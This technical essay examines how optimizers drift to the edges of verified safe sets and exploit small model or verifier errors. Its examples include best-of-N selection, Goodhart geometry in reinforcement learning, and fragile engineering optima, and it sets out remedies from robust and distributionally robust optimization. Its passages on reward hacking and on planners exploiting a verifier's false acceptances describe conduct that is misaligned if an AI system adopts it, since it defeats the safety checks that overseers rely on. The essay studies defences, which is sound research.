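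The percentages from the experiment don't apply to a formal verifier, because its errors are likely to have a different pattern. A neural network may make scattered mistakes, some on low-scoring responses. If a formal verifier has a single wrong limit, its false acceptances all lie in a strip next to that limit, such as the temperatures from 147 to 150 °C. When performance improves towards the limit, these options score highest, and the risk rises as fast as the bounds allow.

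The requirement that candidates be independent excludes many planners. Some search a tree of possible steps, and others revise a rejected plan until it passes. Wachi and colleagues think such methods may amplify errors more because each attempt builds on earlier scores, but they didn't test this. A planner that repairs a rejected plan with the smallest possible change would tend to stop just inside V, where small errors matter most.

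They also propose a way to limit amplification, which is to keep the planner's choices close to a random choice among accepted plans. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted plans. Let C be the sum of p(x)²/r(x) over all accepted plans x, where p(x) is the probability that the planner returns x, and r(x) is the probability of x under random choice. C is 1 if the planner chooses at random and rises as it concentrates on fewer plans. The risk is then at most

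κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)),

however many candidates the planner draws. For example, a planner that picks at random from the best half of the accepted plans has C = 2. If κ is 1 per cent, the formula limits its risk to about 11 per cent. (For this particular rule the limit is really 2 per cent, since no plan becomes more than twice as likely.)

In the simulation, a method of this kind kept the risk between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent at every N. But it can't remove the false acceptances already in V, and it also weakens selection when selection would help. With Skywork and 256 responses, the method returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for taking the highest-scoring response.

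### The geometry of policies

Search can also mean improving a single policy step by step, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why this can help at first and then do harm. The paper considers errors in the reward, but the geometry is also useful for limits.

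Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The policy's expected reward is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in η and has a single direction of steepest increase. The possible values of η form a polytope, and each vertex corresponds to a deterministic policy. With n states and k actions, the polytope has n(k − 1) dimensions, so with two states and two actions it is a polygon.

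Suppose a system optimizes a proxy reward that differs from the true reward by an angle of less than 90 degrees. From a policy in the interior, it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward. When it reaches a face of the polytope, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward.

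A two-dimensional example shows the turn. Let x be a stirrer's speed and y the amount of a catalyst, each measured from its usual value and limited to between −1 and 1. The proxy reward is 2x + y. The true reward is 2x − y because the catalyst contaminates the product, an effect the proxy leaves out.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The stirrer reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
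| The catalyst reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Until the stirrer reaches its limit, each step adds more speed than catalyst, and the true reward rises. After that, the optimizer can raise the proxy only by adding catalyst, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's own direction, so the risk that the true reward will fall grows with optimization. However, the true reward can also keep rising along every face.

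The researchers measured how often such falls occur in small simulated environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. They paired random true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them. In 19.3 per cent of cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization increased. This percentage isn't an estimate for current AI systems, because it comes from earlier work in simple environments and depends on the range of proxies the researchers chose.

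The faces in these experiments come from what is possible in the environment, and none represents a safety limit. But a specification that caps how often a policy may enter a hazardous state adds another flat face to the polytope. If the cap is slightly too loose, the false acceptances lie in a thin layer just inside that face. An optimizer that reaches the face and moves along it then stays in that layer.

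### Stopping before the true reward falls

The geometry also provides a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The true reward can fall only if the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. So the system should stop before its first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < ‖R‖ sin θ,

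where ‖R‖ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance in its own best direction. (In general this is the length of the proxy reward vector after projecting it onto the polytope's space.)

In the example, ‖R‖ is √5, or about 2.24, and θ is about 53 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.79. The gain per unit of distance is 2.24 on the first stretch but only 1 on the second, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the system when the stirrer reaches its limit, where the true reward is highest.

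The rule works only if θ is large enough. If the designers had believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been about 0.76, and the system would have kept adding catalyst. Karwowski and colleagues accept that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. They suggest estimating θ from the method that produced the proxy or from expert judgements of the true reward.

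If θ is large enough, the rule's drawback is lost performance, because it stops the search as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. If the true reward in the example had been exactly 2x + y, stopping would have lost 0.5 of a possible 3. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The rule also covers only errors in the reward, so a system that follows it can still stop in the thin layer of false acceptances beside a misplaced safety limit.

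*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limiting optimization. It proves that, in its mathematical model, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. An agent of limited capability can still do better than the status quo with a much less informative proxy.

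Instead of stopping early, a system can maximize a different objective. Karwowski and colleagues derive one that equals the lowest reward a policy could receive under any true reward within the angle θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward. It estimates from samples how often the policy takes each action in each state, because calculating this exactly is impractical in large environments.

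## Optimal designs that proved fragile to small errors

Engineers have optimized designs against calculated limits for decades, so we have worked examples of how small an error can ruin an optimal solution. Some of the clearest figures come from linear programming, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints.

### Ninety linear programs

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski studied 90 linear programs from the NETLIB collection. Many coefficients in these programs are numbers such as 8.598819, which probably describe a machine, a process or a forecast that nobody knows to seven digits. They treated such coefficients as uncertain, but treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, *Robust optimization*, 2002). They took the optimal solution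 for the original data, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 per cent, and checked whether the solution still met the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 programs, the solution now violated at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of the constraint's right-hand side. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) add in *Robust Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100 per cent in six of the 13 and reached 210,000 per cent in a program called PILOT4.

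PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, one variable adds 104,958.3 to this sum and seven others subtract 104,934.9, which leaves exactly 23.4 and no slack.

The variable that adds to the sum has a coefficient of 1, which is probably exact, but the other seven coefficients are uncertain. If each of them is really 0.1 per cent larger, they subtract another 105 and the sum falls to about −82, a shortfall of 450 per cent of the required 23.4. Ben-Tal and colleagues also tried independent random errors of up to 0.1 per cent. The solution had no slack, so as expected it violated the constraint half the time, and in 18 per cent of trials it did so by more than 150 per cent.

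The percentages look large partly because 23.4 is small compared with the quantities that nearly cancel. A shortfall of 105 is only 0.1 per cent of 105,000. Whether it matters depends on what the constraint represents. It would wipe out a 23.4 reserve of cooling water, but may go unnoticed in a bookkeeping allowance. The study assumed the size of the errors because nobody had measured them.

Still, every program in the study had a solution that tolerated errors of 0.1 per cent with an objective value less than 1 per cent worse than the original optimum.

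Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found an even more fragile optimum in antenna design. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each one. The total signal has to be between 0.9 and 1 in the desired directions and as weak as possible in most others. The optimal design reduced the unwanted signal to 0.018. But when they randomly changed each ring's amplification by up to 0.1 per cent, the unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536 in 100 trials.

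An error this small can have such an effect only if the separate signals are enormous. In the worst trial, the sizes of the 40 signals must have added up to more than 500,000, although the signals cancelled almost completely in the original design. A design that allowed for errors had an unwanted signal of 0.065, and errors of 0.1 per cent barely changed it. That is more than three times the original design's unwanted signal without errors, but only the second design could be built in practice.

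### Controllers with no guaranteed margin

A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller keeps a system near a target despite random disturbances and noisy measurements. A Kalman filter estimates the system's state from the measurements and a model, and a regulator converts the estimate into a control signal. The design minimizes the expected value of a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort.

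A stability margin is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable, meaning that deviations grow instead of dying out. The gain margin covers differences in how strongly the system responds to the control signal. For example, if a valve lets through 10 per cent more than the model predicts, the real gain is 1.1 times the modelled gain. Control theorists already knew that an optimal regulator that observes the whole state exactly stays stable at any gain from half to twice the modelled one. They didn't know whether this was still guaranteed when the regulator had to rely on a filter's estimates of the state.

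Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered the question with a counterexample. The paper's entire abstract is "There are none."

The counterexample is a system with two state variables. Let q be the weight on accuracy relative to control effort, and σ the intensity of the disturbances when the measurement noise has intensity 1. The strength of the optimal regulator is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and that of the optimal filter is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real gain is m times the modelled gain, stability requires

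1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(df).

| q and σ | f and d | Excess gain that makes the system unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% |
| 9,996 | 102 | 0.01% |

A second condition limits how far the real gain can fall below the modelled one, and this margin also shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow. The tolerance for gain errors can therefore be arbitrarily small, even though every controller in the table is optimal for its own cost and noise.

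Optimality doesn't provide a margin because the objective function averages over disturbances and measurement noise but assumes a single value of the gain. It doesn't distinguish a controller that fails at m = 1.01 from one that fails at m = 2. The filter also uses the modelled gain to predict the system's response to each control signal. If the real gain is different, the controller's own actions produce errors in the estimate, which the regulator then reacts to. Larger values of f and d strengthen both effects.

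Engineers had often tried to make such controllers less sensitive by putting less weight on control effort or assuming stronger disturbances. Doyle pointed out that in this example both changes reduce the margin.

Unlike the reactor planner's solution, an optimal LQG controller doesn't sit exactly at a limit. An unstable system would have an infinite cost, so the controller is always stable in the model. But it can be arbitrarily close to instability, so an optimizer can choose a fragile design even when no constraint is active.

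The result rules out a general guarantee, but a particular LQG controller may still have a large margin. Doyle concludes that designers have to test the margins of each controller. He also suggests designing the filter as if the system had extra noise, which makes the filter less accurate according to the model but may improve the margin.

### Structures that can fail in two ways at once

A slender column under a growing load stays almost straight until the load reaches a critical value, then suddenly bends sideways, or buckles. A metal panel with stiffening ribs can buckle either by bowing as a whole or by wrinkling in the skin between the ribs.

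A designer has a fixed weight of metal to divide between a panel's ribs and its skin. Heavier ribs raise the load at which the panel bows, and thicker skin raises the load at which the skin wrinkles. The panel fails at the lower of the two loads, so the designer keeps moving metal to the weaker part until reaching the best design, where the loads are equal and neither constraint has any slack.

The British engineer J. M. T. Thompson warned in the early 1970s that optimization of this kind can make structures very sensitive to small imperfections. The slide *buckling of perfect and imperfect configurations that exhibit modal interaction* describes the mechanism. Real panels are never perfectly flat, so they bow slightly as soon as they carry a load. The bow adds to the compression in part of the skin, which then wrinkles early. Wrinkled skin is less stiff, so the panel resists bowing less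 and buckles at a lower load than calculated. Sensitivity is greatest near the design where the critical loads for wrinkling and bowing coincide. If wrinkling needs a much higher load than bowing, a slight bow leaves the skin smooth and the two failures don't reinforce each other.

Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, give a simple example with a single column. What they call a "naive" optimization makes the load at which the column buckles equal to the load at which its material yields. For a column with a very small initial tilt θ, the greatest load it can carry is approximately

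P₀(1 − Sθ^(2/3)),

where P₀ is the greatest load for a perfectly upright column and S measures its sensitivity. This is a form of a law discovered by the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter. Because the exponent is less than 1, making the tilt a thousand times smaller makes the loss of strength only a hundred times smaller.

In the simplest version of their model, a naively optimized column ten times as long as it is wide loses about 14 per cent of its strength if it leans by one millimetre per metre, and still loses about 3 per cent if it leans by a tenth of that. In the reactor, by contrast, a one-degree error in the model moves the true limit by only one degree.

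In larger structures, many failures can coincide. Peek and Triantafyllidis (1992), in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, note that many bars in optimally designed trusses often buckle at the same load. An optimizer with more variables can remove spare strength from more places, so it tends to make more failures coincide.

According to *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025), constraining the buckling load affects how much load the optimized structure can carry but doesn't properly control its sensitivity to imperfections. Limiting quantities that describe how the structure behaves just after it buckles does reduce that sensitivity. The designer therefore has to account for sensitivity to imperfections in the optimization problem itself.

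When Kouhia and colleagues minimized sensitivity as well as cost, the best design used the weakest material allowed and a thicker column. The solution was still on a boundary, but the active constraint was now the lower limit on material strength, and reaching it helped make the column less sensitive.

Making a design safer may worsen its objective value only slightly, as it did in the NETLIB programs. *Optimization of Steel Roof Framing Taking into Account the Random Nature* reports that allowing for uncertain parameters made a roof frame clearly safer and negligibly heavier.

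### A planner with the wrong speed

The effect of an error in an AI planner can depend on which part of the model contains it. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that draws random sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the best few and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. To choose the best few, it first discards sequences that violate the most important constraint, then those that violate the next one, and so on. If this would leave no sequences, it keeps those with the smallest violations.

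In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a circular forbidden zone or leaving its workspace. The researchers introduced different errors and ran each version five times. A negative distance in their results means the robot violated the constraint.

| Error | Closest distance to the goal | Smallest distance from the forbidden zone | Smallest distance from the workspace edge |
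|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| A neural network estimates the safety margins | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| The same network, trained on only half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Random noise in the margins | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact margins, but an 80% speed error in the internal dynamics | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

The partly trained network and the noisy margins made the planner treat safe areas as dangerous, so the robot stopped well short of the goal. With the speed error, the robot reached the goal but violated constraints in three of the five runs. The planner correctly calculated the robot's distance from danger at every position it predicted, but the robot ended up in different positions.

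The experiment doesn't show that errors in safety margins are generally harmless. When several sequences satisfy every constraint, this planner chooses the one with the most slack on the lowest-priority constraint, unlike a planner that maximizes performance. An error that made dangerous areas look safe could also have had the opposite effect.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found mixed effects in a harder task, where a robot had to push a block past a forbidden zone that lay across a lane. They first gave the planner exact states and margins, then replaced both with learned predictions. When avoiding the zone had priority over staying in the lane, the share of time spent violating the zone constraint rose from 0.5 to 10.4 per cent. When the lane had priority, the share of time outside it fell from 10.3 to 3.2 per cent. Results varied widely between runs.

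The 80 per cent speed error was also thousands of times larger than the errors in the NETLIB study. Five runs in one environment can't establish how often a smaller error would cause a violation.

### Limits that are safe to reach

In the linear programs, the antenna, the controllers and the structures, the optimizer evaluated each design with a calculation that left out small errors. The calculation therefore did not penalize solutions that depended on large quantities cancelling, an exact gain or a perfectly straight column. The planner's safety check also relied on a single prediction of the robot's movement.

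Researchers often publish examples like these as warnings, so the examples can't show how common fragile optima are. The NETLIB study gives a better indication because it counted failures across a whole group of programs. About one in seven had a violation of more than 50 per cent, which is often enough to justify checking every optimal solution.

Operating at a limit can be routine and safe. A train at the maximum weight permitted on a railway bridge has no slack under the rules, but the bridge can carry considerably more. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that engineers usually increase safety-related dimensions, such as the thickness of bars, by perhaps 30 to 50 per cent. This margin allows for inaccurate models and rare conditions.

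Passing a calculated limit can also be safe if the consequences are mild. *Foreword to the special issue on new developments in structural stability* compares a square tube made of thin plates with a cylindrical shell of the same material, mass and length. The plates can carry more load after they buckle, and some designs use this extra strength. The shell has a much higher calculated buckling load, but it collapses abruptly when it buckles, and small imperfections can greatly reduce the load it can carry. An optimizer that compared only the calculated buckling loads would choose the shell.

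## Robust optimization

The 40-ring antenna was useless in practice because its design was optimal only for one exact set of amplifications. Robust optimization makes tolerance of error part of the problem. Engineers first describe all the values that the uncertain quantities might take, which together form the uncertainty set U. The optimizer may then choose only plans that meet the constraint for every one of those values:

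maximize f(x) subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U.

This is the robust counterpart of the original problem. It doesn't require a probability distribution over the possible values. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes this as the main difference from stochastic optimization, which does.

### Margins for a linear constraint

Suppose a plant uses x₁, …, xₙ kilograms of n different feeds. Each kilogram of feed i releases aᵢ units of heat, and the cooling system can remove d units in total. The engineers know each aᵢ only to within δᵢ, so the true figure is aᵢ + δᵢζᵢ for some unknown ζᵢ. The robust constraint is then

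Σ (aᵢ + δᵢζᵢ)xᵢ ≤ d for every possible ζ.

This amounts to infinitely many constraints, but a plan that meets the worst of them meets them all. It is therefore enough to require

Σ aᵢxᵢ + max Σ δᵢxᵢζᵢ ≤ d,

where the maximum is over all possible ζ. Its value depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

In a box, each ζᵢ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the others are. The heat is greatest when every ζᵢ is 1, so the constraint becomes

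Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ δᵢxᵢ ≤ d.

(If the variables could be negative, |xᵢ| would replace xᵢ in the second sum.)

An ellipsoid excludes cases where many errors are large at once, by requiring ζ₁² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ δᵢxᵢζᵢ is then at most Ω√(Σ δᵢ²xᵢ²), and it reaches this value when ζ is proportional to the list of products δᵢxᵢ. The constraint becomes

Σ aᵢxᵢ + Ω√(Σ δᵢ²xᵢ²) ≤ d.

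In both cases the added term is a margin whose size depends on the plan. Each δᵢxᵢ measures how much an error in aᵢ can affect the plan, so a plan that doesn't use a feed needs no margin for it.

Suppose the cooling limit is 100 and there are two feeds. Feed A earns 3 per kilogram and releases 2 units of heat, give or take 0.5. Feed B earns 2.9 and also releases 2 units, give or take 0.1. Without protection, the optimizer uses 50 kilograms of A and earns 150, and the plant overheats if A releases any more heat than expected. With a box, A counts as 2.5 units per kilogram and B as 2.1, so the optimizer switches to 47.6 kilograms of B and earns 138. A flat margin that lowered the cooling limit to 80 would also protect the plant, but the optimizer would then use 40 kilograms of A and earn only 120.

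The box requires a large margin when many numbers are uncertain. If a plan uses one kilogram of each of 25 feeds, and each heat figure is uncertain by 3 units, the box requires a margin of 75 units. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3 requires 45. With the ellipsoid's margin, the chance of overheating is at most exp(−Ω²/2), or 1.1 per cent, if the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed their bounds.

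These problems are usually practical to solve. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes a result by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski that robust linear programs are tractable for most uncertainty sets of practical interest. Where no formula exists, Gorissen and colleagues recommend solving the problem for a few scenarios, searching U for a scenario that breaks the solution, adding it and solving again. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses the same loop. The result is robust only if the search reliably finds scenarios that break the solution.

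### The budget of uncertainty

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) proposed a simpler way to avoid the box's pessimism. The engineer chooses a number Γ, the budget of uncertainty, and the plan must work whenever at most Γ of the coefficients take their worst values. (If Γ is not a whole number, one more coefficient can move part of the way to its worst value.) The margin is the sum of the plan's Γ largest exposures. Setting Γ = 0 gives no protection, and setting Γ = n gives the full box.

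In the example with 25 feeds, a budget of 15 gives the same margin as the ellipsoid, 45 units, and the same bound on the chance of overheating, exp(−Γ²/2n). When exposures are unequal, the ellipsoid gives a better score for the same bound, but the budget keeps the problem linear and therefore easier to solve.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a loading problem with 200 items and a weight limit of 4,000, where each item's weight could differ from its stated value by up to 10 per cent. The best load without protection was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced the value by 5.5 per cent, to 5,283. With a budget of 36.8, the reduction was 1.54 per cent, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57 per cent.

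Larger problems require a proportionally smaller budget for the same protection, because independent errors tend to cancel. Bertsimas and Sim calculated that keeping the chance of a violation below 1 per cent takes a budget of about 24 for 100 uncertain coefficients, but only about 105 for 2,000.

This saving depends on the errors being independent. If a faulty scale had made all 200 stated weights 10 per cent too low, the load chosen with a budget of 36.8 would have exceeded the limit by roughly 7 per cent. Errors in a world model can easily share a cause, since one wrong assumption may affect every prediction.

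### The edge moves

Suppose the reactor's engineers want protection against errors of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The worst case is a runaway temperature of 140 °C, so the robust constraint is t ≤ 140 and the planner chooses 140 °C. This lowers the yield by 3.5 points, slightly more than the minimum loss of 3 points calculated from the multiplier.

This is a good bargain, because by the engineers' own estimate the chance of an unsafe setting falls from 50 to 2.3 per cent.

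But the planner is still at an edge, because a robust counterpart is an ordinary constrained problem with a smaller permitted set. Whatever drives solutions to the boundary of V also drives them to the boundary of the smaller set. The pressure towards the edge is even slightly greater, because the multiplier at 140 °C is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

Now suppose the model is wrong by 12 degrees, which is more than the ten-degree margin covers, and the reactor runs away at 138 °C. The planner's setting is two degrees above that. Only the top 5 per cent of the settings that the robust constraint permits, which range from 100 to 140 °C, are unsafe, but the planner has chosen the most dangerous of them.

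Robust optimization gives no guarantee when the actual data falls outside the uncertainty set U. Gorissen and colleagues list as a basic assumption of the method that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within the prespecified uncertainty set". This is reasonable for a factory, where a manager can decide which errors to protect against, but in a safety case it makes the guarantee depend entirely on the choice of U.

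The engineers could enlarge U, but each extension would reduce the yield by more than the last. Protecting against errors of 20 degrees would lower it by another 4.5 points, and protecting against errors of 30 degrees would lower it by a further 5.5 points.

Several plans may perform equally well in the worst case and differ only in other cases. Gorissen and colleagues describe a second optimization that picks among such plans, for example by maximizing performance under the most likely values. The same step could instead pick the plan with the most slack, adding protection without worsening the worst case.

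### Proofs over a set of world models

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a proof to cover a set of world models. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, even a single model can return a set of probability distributions for each action instead of just one. Either way, the verifier accepts a plan only if it meets the specification in every case, so the proof is a robust constraint, and the set of models or distributions is its uncertainty set.

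Let V(m) be the set of plans that pass under model m. The verified safe set is the intersection of V(m) over all m in U. It contains no false acceptances if every unsafe plan fails under at least one model in U.

This condition doesn't require U to contain the true model. If the reactor runs away at 145 °C, a model that puts the figure at 140 °C protects it just as well. Different models can also rule out different unsafe plans. But for every unsafe plan the planner could choose, U must include at least one model that rules it out.

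To see how an omitted hypothesis can matter, suppose the planner also sets the feed rate, from 1 to 3, and total output is the yield times the rate. In every model in U, the runaway temperature is between 140 and 160 °C and does not depend on the feed rate. The true runaway temperature is 150 °C at a rate of 1 and falls by 6 °C for each unit increase in the rate. Operators have always used a rate of 1, so their data fit the models well and a range of 10 °C either way looks generous.

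The planner sets the temperature to 140 °C and the feed rate to 3, because no model in U rules this out. At that rate the reactor runs away at 138 °C. The models' 12-degree error was absent in ordinary operation. It arose when the planner changed the feed rate, whose effect on safety the models left out. If U had included a model with the correct effect, still allowing for errors of ten degrees, the limit at a rate of 3 would have been 128 °C. The yield would have been 78.5, with ten degrees of real slack.

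A wider range of runaway temperatures can protect against an omitted hypothesis if the omission happens to have a similar effect, but this protection is unreliable.

The most ambitious way to avoid omitting hypotheses is to use no world model and require the specification to hold in all possible worlds. This is the highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models. But almost any useful plan causes harm in some conceivable world, so such a proof might cover a limit on what a program outputs but could hardly cover a limit on the effects of those outputs.

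Someone therefore has to choose U. Outsiders can inspect the list of models, but it is much easier to challenge a listed assumption than to notice a missing one. The developer usually knows the system best but also gains from a small set, which is a reason to have outside experts add hypotheses before the search begins. AI systems could also help, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write candidate world models. But if the same system also writes the plans, the set may omit the hazards that the system overlooks when planning.

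They also propose a safeguard in case U is wrong. The operators would monitor the system while it runs, and if observations contradict the world model, a trusted backup controller would take over. In the example, the reactor might heat up faster at the higher feed rate than any model in U allows, and the backup would cut the feed. This can catch hazards that nobody thought of, but only if the contradiction appears early enough to act on and the backup is safe under the conditions the models got wrong.

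### When the set is too large

The opposite mistake is to include so much in U that the remaining plans are poor, or that there are none. One cause is a misunderstanding of what the set is for. Gorissen and colleagues warn against assuming that a plan needs a set containing the true values with 99 per cent probability in order to be safe with 99 per cent probability. Suppose there are ten uncertain numbers with independent normal errors. A sphere that contains the true values only half the time has a radius of about 3.1 standard deviations, and a plan that meets a linear constraint throughout that sphere will meet it about 99.9 per cent of the time in reality. Most of the values outside the sphere are harmless to that plan. (Their own figure is far more extreme because it uses the squared radius.)

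Postponing some decisions until more is known can also recover performance. In adjustable robust optimization, the optimizer chooses a rule that sets the later decisions based on what people have observed by then. Gorissen and colleagues give a small example with three decisions and two uncertain numbers. If the optimizer has to fix everything in advance, it can guarantee a score of 29. If two of the decisions can wait until people know whether the first number is above or below zero, the guarantee rises to 31. Learning whether the second number is above or below zero does not improve the guarantee, so people can also use the method to find which measurements are worth making.

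In the reactor, a small test batch might measure the model's error to within three degrees before the main run. If the measured error is zero, the planner can safely run at 147 °C instead of 140, for a yield of 86.6. This recovers most of the lost yield, but the planner uses all of the extra room the test allows, so safety now depends on the test being accurate to within three degrees.

### Sets fitted to data

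A learned world model may describe the world with a thousand numbers that have no physical meaning, so nobody can judge from experience how wrong each could be. Several groups therefore use conformal prediction to fit the uncertainty set to data. They compare the model's predictions with the outcomes of n held-out cases, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 cases and δ at 10 per cent, this is the 90th smallest error. The error in a new case will be no larger than this with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means it comes from the same source.

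*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robots that plan from camera images. The planner surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid of possible errors, calculates how these errors would accumulate over the plan, and tightens the safety constraint by the resulting margin. To keep the total chance of an error outside the ellipsoid below δ over T steps, it allows a chance of only δ/T at each step. For 40 steps and a δ of 10 per cent, this requires at least 399 held-out cases. With fewer, the method makes the ellipsoid infinite, because the data can't support a finite one at that confidence level.

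They compared this planner with versions that had the same constraint but no margin, and with one that had no constraint. Each task had about 35 simulated trials, and the table gives the share that stayed safe.

| Task | No constraint | Constraint without a margin | Constraint with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint within a set range | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a cube while staying below 9 cm | 0% | 25–31% | 94% |
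| Move a rope past an obstacle | 54% | 69–78% | 100% |

Without a height limit, the planner in the cube task tended to lift the cube too high, so the limit ruled out motions it would otherwise have chosen. When the limit had no margin, the cube exceeded it in most trials, although the planner had predicted that it would stay below. Adding a margin reduced task success only slightly in the rope task, where the robot reached its goal in 89 per cent of trials with the margin and 92 per cent without. In the joint task, the margin made no difference to safety, presumably because the prediction errors were too small to matter.

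The ranges in the table come from two versions without a margin, one of which also had to stay near the data. That requirement raised the safe share from 25 to 31 per cent with the cube and lowered it from 78 to 69 per cent with the rope. With so few trials, neither change means much, but staying near the data clearly wasn't a substitute for the margin.

Planning for the same size of model error everywhere reduces performance where the model is accurate. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) instead adjusts the set of possible errors based on images from a robot's camera, so a vehicle could allow for larger errors on gravel than on tarmac. It reports safer and more efficient plans than methods that use one setting everywhere.

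The search for the worst case can also cause excessive caution, because it is itself an optimization. It looks for the most harmful possibility in U, which tends to lie at the edge of U, where the possibilities are least plausible. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) found that the search can select states that a learned model rates as likely but that could never occur. The planner then rejects good actions to avoid impossible outcomes. They therefore limit the worst case to predictions that are close to the model's own and also resemble the training data, and they use conformal prediction to set both limits.

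Seo and Bajcsy tested their safety filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular zone despite unseen sideways and forward pushes. A filter that did not account for the pushes missed 34 per cent of the unsafe states. A filter that drew ten predictions and used the worst missed only 2 per cent, but it also flagged 16 per cent of the safe states as unsafe. Seo and Bajcsy's filter missed 7 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent. When the filters had to steer the car, theirs failed least often, in 2.1 per cent of runs, compared with 3.4 per cent for the ten-prediction filter and 21.8 per cent for the filter that did not account for the pushes. On a real robot arm, their method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

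All of these sets are limited by their data. An optimizer can break the exchangeability assumption by choosing plans unlike those in the held-out cases, or plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. Nath and colleagues make the assumption more plausible by collecting data from varied starting points and goals, and by keeping the whole range of predicted states inside the region the data cover. In the reactor with a variable feed rate, a similar restriction would have kept the planner at a rate of 1.

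Other methods try to keep a guarantee without staying so close to the data. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) weights the held-out cases to allow for the difference between the data and the conditions the plan will meet. In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, this was safer than using a fixed error bound, especially outside the data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to perform well and to increase the number of steps for which the verifier can prove it safe. That number is limited because errors accumulate and no data-fitted set supports a proof indefinitely.

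## Distributionally robust optimization

Robust optimization treats every value in the uncertainty set alike, however likely it is. Suppose an engineer thinks the reactor's model is probably within five degrees of the truth but could possibly be off by forty. With a plain uncertainty set, the engineer has to either plan for a forty-degree error or ignore that possibility. Stochastic optimization accounts for likelihood, but it needs the right probability distribution, which the engineer rarely knows.

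Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise. It assumes that the uncertain quantity has a probability distribution, but that the engineer knows only a family to which this distribution belongs, called the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. If 𝒫 is the ambiguity set and ℓ(x, z) is the loss from option x when the uncertain quantity equals z, the problem is to

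minimize, over x, the largest average of ℓ(x, z) under any distribution in 𝒫.

A safety limit usually becomes a requirement that the chance of breaking it is at most ε under every distribution in 𝒫.

For the reactor, 𝒫 might contain every distribution of the error e with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Some of these distributions allow an error of −40 degrees, but none gives it a probability above about 1.5 per cent.

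### Known mean and variance

By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that a quantity falls at least s below its mean is at most σ²/(σ² + s²), where σ is its standard deviation. Setting this equal to ε and solving for s gives the margin

s = σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

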